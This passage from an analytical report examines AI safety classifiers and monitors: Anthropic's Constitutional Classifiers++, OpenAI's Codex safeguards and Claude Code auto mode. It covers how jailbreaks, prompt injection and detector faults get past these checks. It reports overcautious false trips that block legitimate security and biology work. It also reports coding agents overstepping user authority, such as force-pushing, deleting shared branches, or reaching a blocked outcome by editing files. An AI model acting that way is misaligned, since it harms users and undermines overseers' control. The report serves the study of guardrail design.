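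OpenAI does a similar calculation for an automatic code reviewer but chooses the opposite setting. The formula also subtracts a penalty for the time a person spends checking each comment. A missed bug in one program is rarely a catastrophe, and programmers stop reading comments that are often wrong, so OpenAI first makes the comments reliable and only then tries to catch more bugs.

### Who bears the cost, and what outsiders cannot check

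The formula adds up losses and benefits that fall to different people. Harmless users lose time to false trips, the public benefits from any attack prevented, and Anthropic gets to sell the model earlier. The losses also vary widely among users. Someone who asks about biology once a month may lose a dollar's worth of time, but a toxicologist whose every request falls back has in effect lost access to the model. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

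False trips in cybersecurity can also create danger. Anthropic agrees with the common view among security experts that finding and reporting vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. If a classifier stops a defender who would have found and fixed a flaw, the flaw stays open to attackers. A false trip can therefore cause some of the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent, so the threshold for tripping should be higher.

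A further objection is that the figures leave out how many harmful requests the extra trips catch. A wider margin is worthwhile only if they catch enough. If a false trip costs $1 and a missed harmful request costs $10,000, at least one in about 10,000 extra trips has to be correct. Anthropic has published diagrams of the margin, but they have no numbers on them.

The closest thing to a miss rate comes from its tests with simulated attackers. According to SC Media, the guardrail blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when nobody tried to evade it. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could go back whenever the guardrail blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement, but the tasks were mostly simple, and the tests don't measure the share of real harmful requests that get through.

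There is less information about biology. Anthropic said it had verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Suppose again that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the old classifier blocked them all. An 85% fall in fallbacks spares 8,500 of every 10,000 requests, which saves harmless users $8,500 at $1 each. If the new classifier misses 10% of the harmful requests, the expected cost is $1,000, and the change is clearly worthwhile. If a missed request costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the expected cost is $10,000, and the change does more harm than good. Without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

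### Codex and the silent switch to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its rules call for extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out, so it applied a safety margin to the whole model, much as Anthropic applied one to individual requests.

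The safeguards included classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that such signs are hard to interpret because a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI warned that while it adjusted the classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security workers.

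Within a week, users noticed that an older model, GPT-5.2, was sometimes answering in place of the new one. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower on February 12 and felt very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model for a completed answer, though Codex had shown no notice of the switch. The log doesn't record why the model changed, so it can't show whether a classifier had flagged anything.

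In a Hacker News discussion that usefulposter started, one commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI's system to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse. The commenter added that the company seemed to have fixed it and that most people needed to do nothing to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex. Another commenter thought that charging for one model and delivering a worse one amounted to stealing.

It is unclear how many people the bug affected. OpenAI's two launch documents predate it. *Cybersecurity checks*, a later OpenAI guide for developers, predicts that safeguards will affect "only a small portion of traffic", but this prediction is for OpenAI's API, which has different safeguards from Codex. A bug that affects a small share of requests can still affect many accounts, because one wrong flag may be enough to change how the system treats an account.

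The switch was silent, so the number of complaints isn't a good guide to how many users were affected either. The subscriber noticed only because the two models felt different and the software kept a log. Others may have blamed a bad day or a badly worded request. By June 2, OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and KenkoGeek (2026), a user of its developer forum, was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back.

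### From one request to a whole organisation

OpenAI may also temporarily revoke a developer's access to its current cybersecurity models if suspicious activity in the developer's traffic passes certain thresholds. The revocation usually lasts seven days, but developers who think it is a mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access sooner.

If a developer attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the user whose traffic looks suspicious. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation. For example, if an app has 500 users and each has a 0.1% chance per month of setting off a false alarm, an average of half a user per month would lose access by mistake with identifiers. Without them, and if one user's alarm is enough to pass the organisation's threshold, there is a 39% chance each month that all 500 will lose access. That is an average of about 197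 users a month, nearly 400 times as many, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both cases.

OpenAI describes human review least clearly for its most disruptive action, revoking a whole organisation's access. It says that it revokes a single user's access after human review and warnings, but it mentions neither step for organisations. It also says, more generally, that it may limit access while it reviews the activity, which would mean that the classifier acts first and a person looks at the case later.

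OpenAI keeps no record of some customers' data, by agreement. It also blocks individual requests from these customers, sometimes in the middle of an answer, perhaps because it has less stored material to examine afterwards. If the flags add up, a user or the whole organisation can lose access too.

Individual subscribers can also receive warnings about their accounts. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user asked OpenAI which activity had caused the warning, which policy it had supposedly violated and whether someone could review the case. The user denied doing anything that could reasonably count as abuse. Readers can't verify that from the post, but a false warning is hard to contest when the email doesn't identify the activity that caused it.

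### Identity as a second kind of evidence

A user who keeps setting off the cybersecurity classifier may work in cybersecurity. Running more classifiers on the same requests won't reveal this, but proof of the user's identity and employer might. With the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity on a website and companies request access for a whole team. Approval for what is now the programme's first level, Daybreak Blue, applies to a particular person or service using a particular model and product. A second level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval.

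A flagged user is less likely to be malicious if they are verified. Suppose one in 100 unverified people who ask for help with exploits is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 verified people. Suppose also the classifier is 100 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a harmless one. A flagged user then has a 50% chance of being malicious if unverified, but only 1% if verified. Under the 9% threshold from the ban example, the operator should act against the unverified user but not the verified one.

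This works only if malicious people have trouble getting verified. A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its verified status, and an employee with a genuine job can still misuse the model. OpenAI therefore still applies its usage rules to verified users. It also tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check that the user has permission for each one, since approval for an account doesn't show that a particular target is lawful.

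Identity verification also helps only if the guardrail takes this second piece of evidence into account. The subscriber who found GPT-5.2 in the logs reported that the problem came back after they had verified their identity. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a bug.

Anthropic also lets security workers apply for verification that loosens the cybersecurity classifiers on some Opus models, though not on Opus 5.5. Its life sciences programme gives verified organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Because that programme is for organisations, an independent biologist may find it harder to get access than a company asking the same questions.

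## Constitutional Classifiers++: combining two detectors

Besides using proof of identity, a guardrail can get more evidence by examining the exchange itself in two different ways. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that does this. It was designed to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One detector uses the model's internal activity, the other uses the text of the conversation, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether the system stops the answer.

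### The systems it replaced

The classifiers are named after a constitution, a set of written rules from which Anthropic generates artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges as training data. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

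The first version used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. A harmful answer can seem harmless without the question, so the researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together and repeats the check as the model writes more of the answer. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but took 50% more compute.

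To save money, the researchers then built a cascade in which a text classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. Because the small classifier still read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, so they looked for a first stage that cost almost nothing.

### A score from the model's own activity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model calculates a long list of numbers, its activations, on the way to choosing the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w) learned in training, then adds the results and a constant (b):

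z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

The result, z, is a logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, +4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%.

The probe adds little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

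### Why one odd token can't stop an answer

The probe produces a score for every token, and a long answer has thousands of tokens. If one high score were enough, a single odd token could cause a false trip, much as brief false spikes from one data unit made the A330 dive. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the scores (logits) over 16 tokens at a time during training. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +20, the average is (20 − 45) / 16, or about −1.6, which still indicates a harmless exchange. If the text then turns harmful and every new token scores +3, the average becomes positive at the ninth new token. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

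Averaging a probe's scores over too many tokens hides harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. A probe that took weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and used the highest of these missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

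The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave high-scoring tokens far more weight in training, so that a token at +3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. A low score early in a harmful exchange then brings almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. In their tests, probes trained without smoothing or this weighting let the most attacks through.

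### The second detector and the final score

When the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by giving its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 further training. The classifier produces its own logit, and the software combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the final score is high enough, the guardrail trips. Otherwise, the answer continues.

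Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded the system's decisions but did not act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Scientists probably benefit most from the second stage, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

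The 0.05% is a flag rate that includes any correct flags, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Neither document gives the number of correct flags.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find jailbreaks. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first row shows the older design with separate classifiers, which the researchers rebuilt for this comparison.

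| System | Relative computing cost | Refusal rate on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system uses the least compute and had the lowest vulnerability rate, but it would refuse about 140 more requests per million than the cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, based on a drop from the 0.38% it reported for the first version to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about 32%. The systems protected different Claude models at different times, so some of the differences between them may come from the traffic.

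Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but they found no method that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same headline results in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Finding one vulnerability is too little evidence to establish that the final system is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better.

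Red-teamers in a paid contest can also miss attacks that more determined experts would find. No one in this contest found a method that defeated the text cascade on all eight questions, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Does the probe add new information?

The researchers tested pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and measured how closely the rankings matched. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier matched less closely than those from two text classifiers. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also let through the fewest attacks of any pair, and did clearly better than either one alone. Pairing two text classifiers took more compute and helped only modestly.

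The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to test that pair, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But equal weights worked almost as well for the best-performing pair, so this probably matters little.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those in the text. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence for this than the low correlation, because two detectors can have similar rankings when both are right, and a bad detector can correlate weakly with a good one just because its scores are noisy. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that the average correlation between monitors barely predicts how much combining them helps. Choosing monitors by the correlation of their errors alone didn't help either, and neither method beat the best single monitor. The paper also found that monitors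 become more alike as they become more capable, so Anthropic would have to measure the benefit again whenever it replaced either detector.

Some other evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers have different weaknesses. Anthropic reproduced a new method of getting past classifiers that outside researchers had reported. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggested probes may resist this method better than text classifiers do.

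The two detectors still share a source of error in their training data. In the experiments, the researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the text classifiers' training exchanges, with labels from another Constitutional Classifier. Both detectors would therefore learn any mistake in the constitution. Bugs in the surrounding software can also disable both detectors at once. The researchers report that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development.

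### What still depends on one signal

The text classifier does not run on the about 94.5% of traffic that scores below the escalation threshold, so if the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score from beginning to end, no second detector in this system can correct it. If the probe failed to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, for example, the system would miss at least 2% of them even with a perfect text classifier. Anthropic can reduce this risk by setting the threshold low, and the system escalates about 110 exchanges for every one it flags. The probe also scores the answer as the model writes it, so it has more than one chance to catch a harmful exchange.

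Above the threshold, both scores count, but a strong probe score can outweigh a text classifier that points the other way. If the probe's logit is +4 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is

0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = +0.4.

The combined score corresponds to a probability of about 60%, although the text classifier alone gives 2%. With a final threshold of zero, these scores would trip the guardrail, and the classifier's logit would have to be below about −4.9 to prevent it. With a threshold of +1, the same scores would not trip it. How easily one detector can overrule the other therefore depends on the final threshold, which Anthropic has not published.

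The text classifier alone can also cause a missed trip. If the probe correctly gives a harmful exchange +1 but the classifier wrongly gives it −4, the final score is −1.25 and the answer continues. One wrong signal can therefore still cause either error, but above the threshold it must be strong enough to outweigh the other score.

### Averaging or agreement?

Anthropic could instead have required each detector's score to pass its own threshold. Scores of +4 and −4 would then never cause a trip. But this rule ignores how far each score is above or below its threshold, so a score just below one threshold would prevent a trip however high the other score was.

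To illustrate the drawback, suppose each detector's logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on −3 for harmless exchanges and +3 for harmful ones, and the two detectors' errors are independent. The operator sets the thresholds so that every rule has a false trip rate of 1%. The last column shows what happens to harmless exchanges if one detector breaks and always reports +20. In that column, the single-detector rule uses the broken detector.

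| Rule | Missed trips | False trips with one detector stuck at +20 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 25% | 100% |
| Either detector can trip | 11% | 100% |
| Both must agree | 8% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 3% | Nearly 100% |

Averaging the two scores works best when both detectors make only ordinary errors, because a high score from one can make up for a slightly low score from the other. It works much worse than requiring both detectors to agree when one score is far too high, as one sensor reading was on the A330. If one detector is stuck at −20, both rules miss nearly everything.

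Averaging also helps less when the detectors' errors overlap, as they probably do here. An operator could keep part of the benefit and limit the damage by capping each logit, say at +3 and −3, before averaging. With Anthropic's weights and a final threshold of +1, one detector at +3 could then trip the guardrail if the other were neutral, but not if the other were at −3.

### Two-stage systems at Google and OpenAI

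Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a probe with a language model differently. Their probe checks prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for harmful cybersecurity requests, and they set two thresholds for its score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. It uses a language model only when the score falls between the two, and the model's classification then replaces the probe's.

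This system sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large. It cost about a fiftieth as much to run as sending every prompt to the language model. Each decision still rests on a single detector, and a very high probe score trips the guardrail with no second check. A faulty probe is therefore more likely to cause a false trip here than in Anthropic's system. The research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the paper doesn't say that the live product uses this cascade.

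OpenAI's two-tier monitors began with biology, in the system it introduced with ChatGPT Agent. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a language model trained to reason about safety rules decides whether the content is dangerous enough to block. The first tier can be simple because it doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, but any dangerous conversation it fails to classify as biology never reaches the second tier.

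OpenAI used the same arrangement for cybersecurity in GPT-5.3-Codex. It set the first tier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second tier caught 88.8% of the answers it should have blocked, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged should have been blocked. If the two tiers' misses were independent and these rates held for the same answers, the whole system would catch about 80% of the answers it should block.

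In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added detectors that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If one of them flags an answer, the software pauses it while a separate check examines the content. The software blocks the answer if this check confirms the harm and resumes it otherwise. To block an answer this way, OpenAI requires both the detector and the check to flag it, whereas Anthropic averages its two detectors' scores. A false alarm from the activation detector alone therefore causes only a short delay, but a harmful answer still gets through if the second check wrongly clears it.

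OpenAI reports that the whole monitor caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases in a difficult test set. It caught 87.7% when checking prompts and 89.7% when checking answers. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, both checks missed 5.2% of cases. That is about four times the 1.3% expected if their misses were independent, which suggests that when the monitor misses a harmful prompt, it is more likely to miss the answer too.

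OpenAI tried to "decorrelate" one pair of safeguards by keeping the model's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from its work on the classifiers. This addresses the weakness that Anthropic's two detectors share, though both of OpenAI's safeguards still follow the company's own view of what is dangerous.

OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 and built on them for its more capable model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

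### Could a better probe work alone?

Developers add a second stage mainly because probes have been less accurate than language models that read the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe from Reflection AI that was more accurate than a language model. The probe carries information forward from earlier tokens, so each score can reflect the whole conversation. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled segments of agents' work. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless test conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

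A guardrail that used this probe alone would again depend on one signal to limit both kinds of error. The 5% limit is 100 times Anthropic's flag rate, although ordinary traffic should set off fewer false alarms than the test's harmless conversations, which were deliberately difficult. Because harmful conversations are rare, most of the probe's alarms would still be false unless its false-alarm rate were far lower than in the test.

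## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier in place of human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original mode, it stops for the user's approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, which became the default for most plans in August 2026, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. The agent may delete a database or publish a password if the classifier wrongly approves an action, and a job may stop halfway if it wrongly blocks one.

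### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary guards for the same coding agent. One asks a person to approve five actions, and the other asks for hundreds of approvals. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person answering the second guard clicks "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through, so the second guard protects less than the first.

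According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. The ways they avoid the prompts are better evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. About half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let any script run.

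Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" is agreeing to run whatever that script contains.

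A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An automatic reviewer that copied these decisions would also copy the ones users made without paying attention.

### From a proposed command to a verdict

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets through most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which programmers can usually undo with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

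In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that approves any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, but Anthropic warns that even these can let a destructive command through if the rule's author didn't foresee every option the command accepts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". The command runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The guardrail blocks the command only if this second decision is also to block.

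Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code repository, and the agent writes a command that deletes every branch on the shared server matching a pattern. The classifier should block the command, because the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user had named the branches and asked the agent to delete them from the server, the classifier should allow the deletion. A specific request like this can override most of the blocking rules, but not the rule against sending secrets or private code to outsiders.

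If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, unlike OpenAI's guardrail package in its default setting.

### What the classifier doesn't read

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the record before the classifier reads it, so that a claim that a file is safe to delete, for example, can't influence the classifier's decision. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's commands, which keeps instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page from reaching the classifier directly.

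In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The missing results also deprive the classifier of facts it may need. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Anthropic has since supplied some facts separately. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

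A separate probe scans the incoming content that the classifier never reads. If a web page seems to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads the page. To succeed, an attacker has to get text past the probe, mislead the agent despite any warning, and make it propose an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the text. The probe and the classifier check different information, unlike the classifier's two stages, which read the same record.

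The probe detects hostile text, so it can't catch mistakes the agent makes on its own. For those mistakes, the classifier is the only automatic check on shell commands, and most edits inside the project folder have no automatic check.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which uses a separate agent to review actions that would go outside a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work freely. This reviewer does read command results, in shortened form, and can look things up itself. This gives it more information, but hostile text can also reach it.

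### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It ran these tests no later than early April 2026, with an older model than the current one.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
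| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A system that trips only when two detectors agree, as with 2-out-of-2 voting in a reactor, usually raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. In auto mode, the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 classified actions is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the reasoning stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. If a wrong block wastes a minute, the trade is worthwhile as long as the average dangerous action does less than about 13 hours' worth of damage. Overwriting a colleague's branch might do less damage than that, but wiping a production database would do far more.

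The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

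### A denial as advice

At a false trip rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 classified actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 0.55, or about 55%,

if the errors are independent. Most blocks might also be wrong. In the example with one dangerous action in 1,000, the classifier would correctly block 83 of every 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. If each block ended the session, long tasks would often fail for no reason.

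Claude Code therefore tells the agent that the classifier blocked the action, usually with the name of the rule it matched. The agent has instructions to find a safer way and not to work around the block, so after a wrong block it typically needs only one retry. Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In one illustrative sample, 720 actions would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer denied seven of them, and Codex found another way in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

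The weakness of this approach is that an agent looking for a safer route may find one that is unguarded but no safer. Both companies therefore limit how often an agent can try. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and the user then has to decide on the next action.

This limit matters because the classifier sometimes errs. Suppose an agent keeps proposing variants of a dangerous command, each with a 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through would be 43% after three tries and 84% after ten. The real figures are probably lower, since similar commands tend to get similar verdicts, but stopping early still helps.

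The circuit breaker can also trip during harmless work. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance of any three given harmless actions all being blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million, so when this happens the blocks almost certainly share a cause. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may treat a company's own storage server as an outsider's and block every upload. The remedy is to ask someone who knows whose server it is. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by chance, but with 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked, reaching it would take about 5,000 classified actions on average.

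Nobody can answer a prompt in an unattended run, such as an overnight job. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the circuit breaker ended these runs. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a misunderstanding about one server doesn't end a long job. The agent can also keep trying, and the main obstacle is the classifier's decision on each attempt.

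### What the testers added

Anthropic justified the new default partly with a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

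| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but would have required a prompt for every action. If both had to agree to block a command, they would have stopped only 137.

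The testers added little mainly because they blocked few commands. Their misses also overlapped with the classifier's, probably because some of the commands looked harmless. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The results also show approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

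The 13.6% may not apply to ordinary users. A paid tester has no project to lose and may assume that nothing in a test environment can do real harm. A programmer who sees a command about to delete their own work has more reason to stop it, but may also be rushing to meet a deadline. Anthropic designed the study and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% comes from far fewer than 1,053 separate tests of the classifier.

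The study also measured only one kind of error. A tester who blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. The 0.4% from the earlier test gives some idea of the classifier's rate, but there is no similar figure for the testers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller independent experiment in which people were far more careful. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. However, they had little time to tire, because they answered only 18 prompts, and the prompts were in plain language and so easier to understand.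 Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

Yan's results offer less support for the idea that people pay attention when software shows them only the suspicious cases. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the remaining ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who decided on every action. When the circuit breaker interrupts a user, they may likewise approve a command that the classifier was right to block.

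Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

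### Tests with higher miss rates

Anthropic's partners tested the classifier with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts even without auto mode, so this test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

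The independent evaluations test auto mode on ordinary but ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, that deliberately left unclear which jobs or files the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

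Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to compare three products, including Qwen Code from the Chinese company Alibaba:

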